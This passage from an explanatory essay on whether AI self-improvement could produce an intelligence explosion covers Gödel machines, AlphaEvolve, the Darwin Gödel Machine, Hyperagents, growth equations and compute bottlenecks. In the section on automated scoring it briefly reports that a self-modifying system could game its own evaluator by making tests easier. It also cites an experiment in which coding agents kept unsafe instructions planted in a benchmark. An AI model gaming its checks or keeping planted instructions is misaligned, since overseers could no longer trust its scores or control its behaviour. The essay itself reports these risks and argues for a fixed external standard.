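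The multiplication has a deeper problem when it is used to predict what better software would achieve alone. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models, where *A* is software quality and *T* is training compute. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*. In the other, which they offer as an extreme case, capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising *A* again to 1,000 increases capability to 100,000 in the first model, but in the second it stays at 10,000 unless compute also grows. Both models can fit the same history while compute keeps growing, so we can't infer from the past rate of software progress how fast AI could improve on a fixed stock of hardware.

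## Programs that improve programs

People made nearly all the inventions behind those gains. In an intelligence explosion, programs would take over that work, including improving themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out a mathematical design for a program that could improve itself, and is among the work Schmidhuber later accused philosophers of overlooking.

### The Gödel machine

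The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, by steering a robot for example. The other searches for proofs. The machine also stores a list of axioms, which are statements it may take for granted. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and what counts as reward. It then works like this:

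1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It tries to prove from the axioms that running the candidate now would bring more expected reward than carrying on unchanged.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate. If not, the search continues.

In the standard version, the quantity to compare is

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

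which is the total reward the machine can expect between the present moment *t* and the end of its life *T*. The searcher has to prove that *u* is higher if the machine switches now than if it doesn't.

"Carrying on unchanged" includes continuing to search, which makes the test much stricter than it looks. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected reward from 80 to 100, but by waiting a day the machine could expect to find a different rewrite and end up with 120. Carrying on then has an expected reward of 120, so no valid proof can show that the first rewrite is better, and the machine waits.

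The rewrite can also change the searcher. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's routines is worth the brief time the change takes. The design needs no separate program to improve the searcher, or further programs to improve that one, because a proof about all future reward already covers the effect on later rewrites. The machine can also replace its own goal, but only if the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. If the best policy is to press the same lever forever, the machine might delete the searcher and keep only the code that presses the lever.

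Every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is guaranteed to be an improvement, as long as its axioms are consistent and describe the world correctly. Nobody has built a practical version. One limit comes from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore pass up some rewrites that would help, because it can't prove that they would.

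Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets about one part in 10³⁰ of that time. If that program needs a thousand steps to finish its proof, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take roughly 30 million years to complete them. A rewrite could make the searcher far faster, but the initial searcher would have to find that rewrite first.

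AI systems are now very good at finding proofs, which reduces the work of searching for them, but a third difficulty remains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. A new testing tool ought to help a program that writes code, but a tool that suits one setup may make the model perform worse in another. Even if the axioms listed every number in the network, the only way to learn how it would behave with the new tool would usually be to run it.

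Engineers routinely adopt changes without proof because the changes worked when tested. Schmidhuber, however, answered worries about unprovable improvements by saying that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until language models could act as agents, and the successors the paper describes also rely on testing changes instead of proving that they help.

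### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves programs by editing and testing them. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, shows it to a Gemini model along with other good attempts, and asks for an edit. It runs the evaluator on the result, stores the new version with its score, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

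Lanier found this approach very disappointing in 2000. Earlier researchers had written fixed rules for mutating programs, and most mutations were useless. Language models are now trained on a great deal of code, so they can generate the kind of edit that a programmer might try.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the previous best of 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. The approach also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

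AlphaEvolve's important results for self-improvement came from Google's own computing system. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also found a better way to divide up a matrix calculation used in training Gemini, which made the routine 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The automated search took days, whereas engineers had been spending months on this sort of tuning. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, a model had sped up the training of its successors.

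The two percentages also show why such a loop can bring smaller gains than expected. They imply that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent, each in a part of the system that still had room for improvement. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each cycle takes months.

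AlphaEvolve can revise the instructions it gives the model, but the model, the evaluator and the overall search procedure stay fixed during a run. Walsh had said that people, not machines, improved machines' learning algorithms. AlphaEvolve weakens that claim only slightly, because it sped up Gemini's arithmetic without changing how Gemini learns.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits whatever program it is given, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It begins with a single coding agent, a language model with a simple harness for running commands and editing files. It can modify the harness but not the model, which in this case is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

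In each of 80 rounds, the system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any copy that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping weaker copies helped, because the line leading to the best agent included two versions that were worse than the ones before them.

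The share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes were mostly sensible engineering. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model pick the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and never benefited from them. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents, not only at the test.

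The gain from 20 to 50 per cent is large partly because the starting agent was deliberately basic. After about two weeks of computing, the best version roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but it was still behind the leading commercial ones. Much of the gain therefore came from rediscovering techniques that engineers already knew.

A further experiment shows how much an agent's model and the program around it depend on each other. When the team swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent with the improved program gained almost ten points, reaching 59.5 per cent, while the basic agent scored 19 per cent, no better than before.

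### Getting better at improving

People use "self-improvement" for achievements that differ greatly in importance. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) separates them by what changes. A chatbot that rereads its answer and corrects a sum has improved an output, but is just as likely to make the same mistake tomorrow. An agent that writes itself a better editing tool and keeps it has improved the system. An agent that finds a better way to choose and test its own changes has improved its ability to improve itself.

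They write one round of the process as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, *F*ₖ)

where *X* is the thing being changed, *F* is the feedback on how well it works, and *I* is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests and accepts the changes. In most systems *I* is the same in every round. Recursive self-improvement in their strict sense requires *I* to change as well, and an improved *I* has to produce larger gains than the old one would have done from the same starting point with the same resources. By that standard, a rising score proves very little. A fixed improver can raise a score for a long time.

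The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly self-improving. Its agents get better at editing code, including their own, but a procedure written by people determines where they look for improvements. The design also depends on the assumption that an agent that is good at the test is good at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the test is programming, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at rewriting itself.

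A lower-scoring agent can be a better starting point for new versions than the highest scorer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), estimates an agent's promise from the performance of all its descendants.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed procedure. Its agent had one part that did a task and another that modified agents, and the second part could rewrite both. It could not change the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. The system first practised on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The team then moved it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

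To measure the improver separately, the researchers froze it and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original improver's best grader typically scored 0, while the practised improver's reached 0.63. Transferring only the part that modifies agents gave nearly the same result, 0.62, while transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.10. During practice, the system had written itself a log of past scores and a memory for its conclusions about what had worked, and both were useful on the new task.

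This is the clearest published sign of a program learning to improve programs in general, but the starting agent's score of 0 exaggerates the difference. That agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the practised improver's gain came from getting the format right.

The results are weaker on whether such gains build on one another. The table includes figures that Liu and colleagues report for MetaRSI-v1, another 2026 system.

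| Test | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents*, 50 attempts, improver frozen | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| *Hyperagents*, 200 attempts, improver free to change | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MetaRSI-v1, gain in the second round | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |
| MetaRSI-v1, total gain over five rounds | 20.7 points | 26.2 points |

With 200 attempts and the freedom to change itself, the original hyperagent almost caught up, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Practice had sped up improvement more than it had raised the level eventually reached. In MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver stayed ahead, but its advantage was 47 per cent in the second round and only 27 per cent over all five. The gain from each further round shrank with both improvers, and these figures exclude the resources used to revise the improver. Tests of a third system, AIDE², compared an AI research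 agent with the improver that had discovered it. After three runs each, the two finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

Revised improvers can beat the originals for a few rounds, but so far the gains have tended to level off. This is far from an explosion, though it is weak evidence that one is impossible. Test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, and points become harder to gain near the top. A frozen model also limits what the code around it can do, as the experiment with Claude 3.7 suggests. An AI company can raise that limit by training new models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues said their method could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they didn't try this because of the computing it would take.

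### Where a computer can keep score

Critics often object that these systems succeed only when a computer can check the results. Their designers largely agree. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automated evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation, because it rules out work that requires manual experiments.

Writing the evaluator can be most of the job even in mathematics, where checking is easy. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This is a small-scale example of Wu's point about measures, because people still supply a good deal of the intelligence by stating precisely what they want.

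*Hyperagents* also relied on automatic scoring, even for predicting whether a paper would be accepted, which is a matter of opinion. The computer compared each prediction with the conference's actual decision. The system reached an accuracy of 0.71, against 0.63 for a reviewing program that people had designed. In the robot task, a physics simulator provided the score. A computer can score results in far more areas than mathematics and programming, wherever there is a good simulator or a large record of human decisions.

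Records of this kind also have a weakness, because matching past decisions is not the same as judging well. In one run, a version of the system predicted 63 per cent of decisions correctly but accepted only a quarter of the papers. In the system's notes, this version is described as "too harsh" and judged worse than one that was 61 per cent accurate and accepted about half. A later attempt to correct the harshness produced a version that accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right about 52 per cent of the time. These figures do not measure whether any version could recognise an important paper that the conference had wrongly rejected.

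A system allowed to improve its own evaluator can raise its score by making the tests easier, so somebody has to keep a fixed standard outside its control. A system can also retain flaws it picked up from its tests after those tests are replaced. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted unsafe instructions in a benchmark. Self-modifying coding agents kept the instructions in later versions, even after the researchers had switched to a clean benchmark.

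The objection is therefore correct about how the present systems work, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because, as Patel argued, a computer can measure many of the results of AI research. The difficulty is more often how much time and computing the measurements take. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. But to be certain that a new training method improves a leading model, a company has to train a leading model with it, which takes months. Otherwise, it has to rely on a smaller experiment.

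## Whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He left out how long each design takes. If the first machine takes one year to design its successor, the second takes two years, the third takes four, and so on, the machines will keep improving forever, but more and more slowly. An explosion requires the machines to get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

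Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated this race with a toy model in Forethought's 2025 report. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. But if each takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

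Even though ideas get harder to find, progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before. It slows down if each doubling takes more than twice as many.

### Evidence that research gets harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

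Thorstad grants that machines would avoid one cause of the decline, which is that people need ever longer to learn what others have already discovered. But the easy discoveries have already been made, so machines would also be left with the harder ones. He therefore thinks forecasters need very strong evidence that growth will keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

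Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence much too weak. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries had yet to be made. He argues that Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer.

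Walsh expected diminishing returns because AI systems had often improved quickly at first and then got stuck. Humans are another discouraging example, because raw scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century and we find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning. Walsh also saw no reason why runaway growth should begin at human intelligence, which is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards.

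This evidence makes it very likely that each advance in AI will take more work than the last, but it doesn't show that each will take more time. A company that discovers a drug doesn't gain more chemists as a result, whereas a company that doubles the efficiency of its AI researchers can run twice as many of them. The argument therefore depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the work each advance requires.

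### Naam's arithmetic

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam observed that the difficulty of interesting problems usually grows faster than their size. Chemists by then had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still could not model most molecules exactly. Even their fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the number of atoms doubles. Naam asked what would happen if designing a mind twice as intelligent likewise took four times as much work.

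Suppose a team of ability 1 builds an AI of ability 2. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, but under the squared rule twice the work gives only √2 times the ability. Its successor is about 41 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next is 19 per cent more intelligent, and the gains shrink until the series stops just short of ability 4, twice that of the first AI. (In an earlier version of the essay, Naam had the first AI designing a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because he had taken the square root of a half instead of two.)

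In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern objected that Naam had assumed a fixed amount of computation for each step. The same relationship could mean that each doubling requires more computation, which an AI with access to more computers might be able to supply.

Naam's ceiling also disappears if the machines keep working. In his calculation, each designer does a set amount of work, starting from nothing, and then stops. If each one instead builds on all the work done before it, the total work has to quadruple for each doubling of ability, while the ability of the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Ability then rises in a straight line without limit instead of stopping at 4. The squared rule still rules out an explosion, as Naam said, but it doesn't stop progress.

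Gwern added that neither Good's argument nor Vinge's requires intelligence to rise without limit, since what matters is how far above people it stops. Small advantages can also have large effects. He compared the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 476 points lower. The rating formula gives Komodo about 94 per cent of the points against him. If it won 94 per cent of games, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

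Naam's second argument, which Gwern mentions only in passing, is about Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time. This argument has the same weakness as Scaruffi's steam engine example, because the engineers did not get faster along with the chips, and Intel had to hire and pay every additional one.

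### An argument from the limits of computation

Chalmers set the condition that people build the first human-level AI by an "extendible method", meaning one that is easy to improve. Drew McDermott, who had earlier criticised Kurzweil, argued on mathematical grounds in *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012) that no such method exists unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but very hard to find. For the hardest problems in NP, the time that known exact methods take can grow exponentially with the problem's size. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only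 about 20 more items in the same time.

McDermott's formal definition required each improved program to quickly solve every problem in one of these hard classes, up to a steadily growing size. Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted that P probably does not equal NP, but replied that an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve all of those problems quickly either. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott agreed with their reply.

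Programs can also take the good-enough shortcuts that Walsh mentioned. There is no known fast method for finding the exact shortest route through a large number of cities, but Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Complexity theory therefore gives very little basis for predicting how far machines could surpass people, or how soon.

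### The growth equation

Economists describe this sort of feedback with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

where *A* is the level of the technology, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* determines how strongly progress so far affects the speed of further progress, and gives three kinds of growth:

- If *p* is less than 1, *A* eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
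- If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If *p* is more than 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date.

The letter *r* causes confusion here. Ord uses it for the exponent, which is *p* above, while Forethought uses it for returns to software research. In Forethought's sense, doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. The two quantities are related but different, and to get from one to the other, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

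1. Let *R* be all the research done so far. By the definition of *r*, efficiency *A* is proportional to *R*ʳ, so *R* is proportional to *A*^(1/*r*).
2. A little more research raises *A* by an amount proportional to *R*^(*r* − 1), which is the same as *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).
3. The chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to *A*, so the amount of research done each month is also proportional to *A*.
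4. Multiplying the gain from each unit of research by the amount of research gives d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(2 − 1/*r*).

So *p* = 2 − 1/*r*, and *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work. With *r* = 2, each doubling therefore takes √2/2, or about 0.71, times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 12/(1 − √2/2), or about 41, months.

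| *r* | *p* | Months for each doubling | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | 68-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 … | 4-fold |

The last row is Naam's squared rule with the ceiling removed.

The derivation assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Ord accounts for this with a number λ, so that doubling the researchers multiplies their monthly research by 2 to the power λ. If *r* comes from past data, in which the number of researchers was growing steadily, it already reflects some of this waste, and the exponent becomes *p* = 1 + λ(1 − 1/*r*). The threshold is still *r* = 1, but the acceleration is gentler. With *r* = 2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the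 model reaches infinity after about 75 months instead of 41.

Thorstad's own example of declining returns, Moore's law, has an *r* far above the threshold, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so *r* was roughly 5. Davidson's estimates, which Forethought quotes, are similar, at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they may be somewhat too high.

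The same figures weaken one of Thorstad's criticisms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposed that the capacity of computer systems had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If the machines then supplied the effort themselves, *p* would be 2. Thorstad objects that the effort had in fact risen 18-fold. He is right, but with *r* = 5 this correction only lowers *p* from 2 to 1.8, and the model still explodes. His better objection is that Bostrom used transistors as a proxy for intelligence.

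### Estimating the returns to software research

The relevant *r* for a software intelligence explosion is the one for software. Eth and Davidson reasoned that researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles three times while total research effort doubles twice, *r* is 1.5.

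They drew most of their figures from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to stand for the effort:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed to learn from rewards | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

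The last estimate is Forethought's own and very rough. The median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, so Forethought divided 28 by 7 to get 4. For language models, the case that matters most, it had only a preliminary analysis by Epoch, which suggested that *r* was at least as high as for image recognition.

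Eth and Davidson then made two upward adjustments. Most of these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, which multiply the gains from better training, so including them might as much as double *r*. Counting new abilities, and not just old abilities at lower cost, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore roughly 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while compute was growing, which would not be the case in an explosion driven by software alone.

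The final range runs from the bottom row of the earlier table, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last, to the top row, where the model reaches infinity in three and a half years. The adjustments are also as large as the disagreement they are meant to settle. For example, someone who accepted the cut for fixed compute but neither of the increases would halve the figure for image recognition to 0.7 and expect progress to fizzle out. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, since the average newcomer to a fashionable field may be more or less able than the people already in it.

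*r* also has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human level. People differ widely in ability, which suggests that human intelligence is not close to a maximum. They also expect the first AI systems able to do all of AI research to use far more computation in training than a brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for greater efficiency.

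A fizzle can still bring a great deal of change. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days and *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The next four would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare that improvement to a year of progress in leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including gains from new hardware. If *r* were 3 instead, the next four doublings would take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

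### Acceleration without infinity

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they benefit a little from one another's discoveries. Then d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*, and the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, 10 researchers become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

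Such cases are rare with smooth growth, because a little duplication, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would push the exponent below the threshold. The cases become normal once the model includes rounds of research, in which an AI designs a successor and someone trains it before it can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and compares it to the delay when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before the microphone can pick it up again.

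If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* cannot reach infinity in that period, however large the gains. Infinitely many rounds fit only if they shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, but the total for rounds of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, even though they also get shorter. If the rounds do shrink quickly enough, the size of the gains hardly matters, because adding the same small amount each time is enough to take *A* to infinity.

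In the example with *r* = 2, the first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. If each doubling is one round and no round can take less than three months, efficiency then keeps doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. By month 41, when efficiency would become infinite in the smooth model, it has risen 128-fold.

Growth that never becomes infinite can still be very fast, because the gain in each round can grow. If *p* = 2, as in Bostrom's case, and *A* increases by *A*² in every round, then *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five rounds. If a round takes six months, that is two and a half years.

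Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but the harness is a small part of what makes AI good at research, and he expects gains of this kind to run out quickly. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to produce gains, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson had suggested using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its next model ten times larger in effective terms and still finish in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to about 20 days. This could work for several rounds, but it is hard to see how it could cut a run to minutes.

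Ord finds it plausible that AI progress will begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as machines take over and the rounds of improvement get shorter, then settle into a faster exponential when the rounds cannot shrink any further. Progress would finally level off as the systems approach some limit. Even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would bring a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerous enough.

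Observers would find it hard to tell these futures apart while they were happening. If monthly growth goes from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continues in that pattern, *A* stays finite for ever, even though the early months look like the start of a curve heading for infinity. The long-run outcome depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached yet. Thorstad gives the example of world population. In 1960 a team led by Heinz von Foerster found that it had been growing faster than exponentially, and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026 if this continued. Growth slowed soon afterwards, and the United Nations now expects a peak. Ord therefore suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

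### What the equation measures

Whether growth accelerates also depends on what *A* stands for. Walsh noted that if intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, its logarithm grows linearly. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Ord sees no agreed way to decide which measures skill better.

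Thorstad's argument is stronger against anyone who treats hardware as a measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

A change of scale can even turn steady progress into a singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined scoring chess programs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. A program's score, *I*, might rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. But if someone reports 1/(1 − *I*) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the measure goes to infinity at the end of the year.

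Some real measures behave like this. If a system's failure rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred, then to one in a thousand, the interval between failures grows tenfold each time, and at perfect reliability it becomes infinite. Ord points out that the time horizon published by the research organisation METR has a similar property. It gives the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks in the test, but it might still be poor at learning on the job.

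Eth and Davidson mostly avoided these problems by basing their estimates on efficiency, which researchers can measure in arithmetic operations. However, their model most directly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and more labour is not the same as more intelligence. Walsh borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that would be unlikely to play chess even if it thought faster. Hutter asked whether the quicker of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. He thought that thinking faster than one's surroundings helps, because it leaves more time to consider each decision, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can get out of the same information.

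Adding more minds raises the same difficulty. Hutter imagined using extra computing power only to add software minds to a simulated society, each with the same computing power as before. No individual would become much more intelligent, though the society might invent things faster, as an ant colony achieves more than an ant. He thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if total computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. He gave little argument for this claim, which Eth and Davidson dispute.

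Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. That is reasonable as long as additional researchers remain useful. But if a system cannot think of the next idea, a million copies of it may all fail in the same way, and *A* could then keep doubling without bringing the idea any closer.

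## Limits set by computing power, experiments and coordination

The growth equation treats AI researchers as the only input to research. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so the number of researchers could double repeatedly while the computing power available for testing their ideas stayed the same. The explosion may therefore run short of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

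### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. If every idea needs its own experiment, the laboratory will still get only ten results a week after hiring 90 more researchers. But if the new researchers can predict which ideas will fail, the same ten experiments might produce far more useful results. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other.

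A common formula for this is

speed = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *C* is research compute and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*, which has no limit. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour there is.

| Research labour | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
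|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| A million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates of ρ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, range from −1.2 to −0.15 in the wider economy. If ρ were −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of less than 6.

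A 30-fold speed-up would still bring a year of progress every 12 days. But that pace would not last, because ideas get harder to find and research effort could no longer grow to compensate. If there is a ceiling, its height determines how much progress occurs before the pace slows.

Limited compute can slow research even when it sets no ceiling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If that share reflects how much compute contributes, researchers contribute the remaining third, and at ρ = 0 doubling their number alone raises research effort by only 26 per cent, the cube root of 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which Chan and colleagues use in their case for an explosion, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Adjusting them for that one-third share gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

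### Opposite answers from the same data

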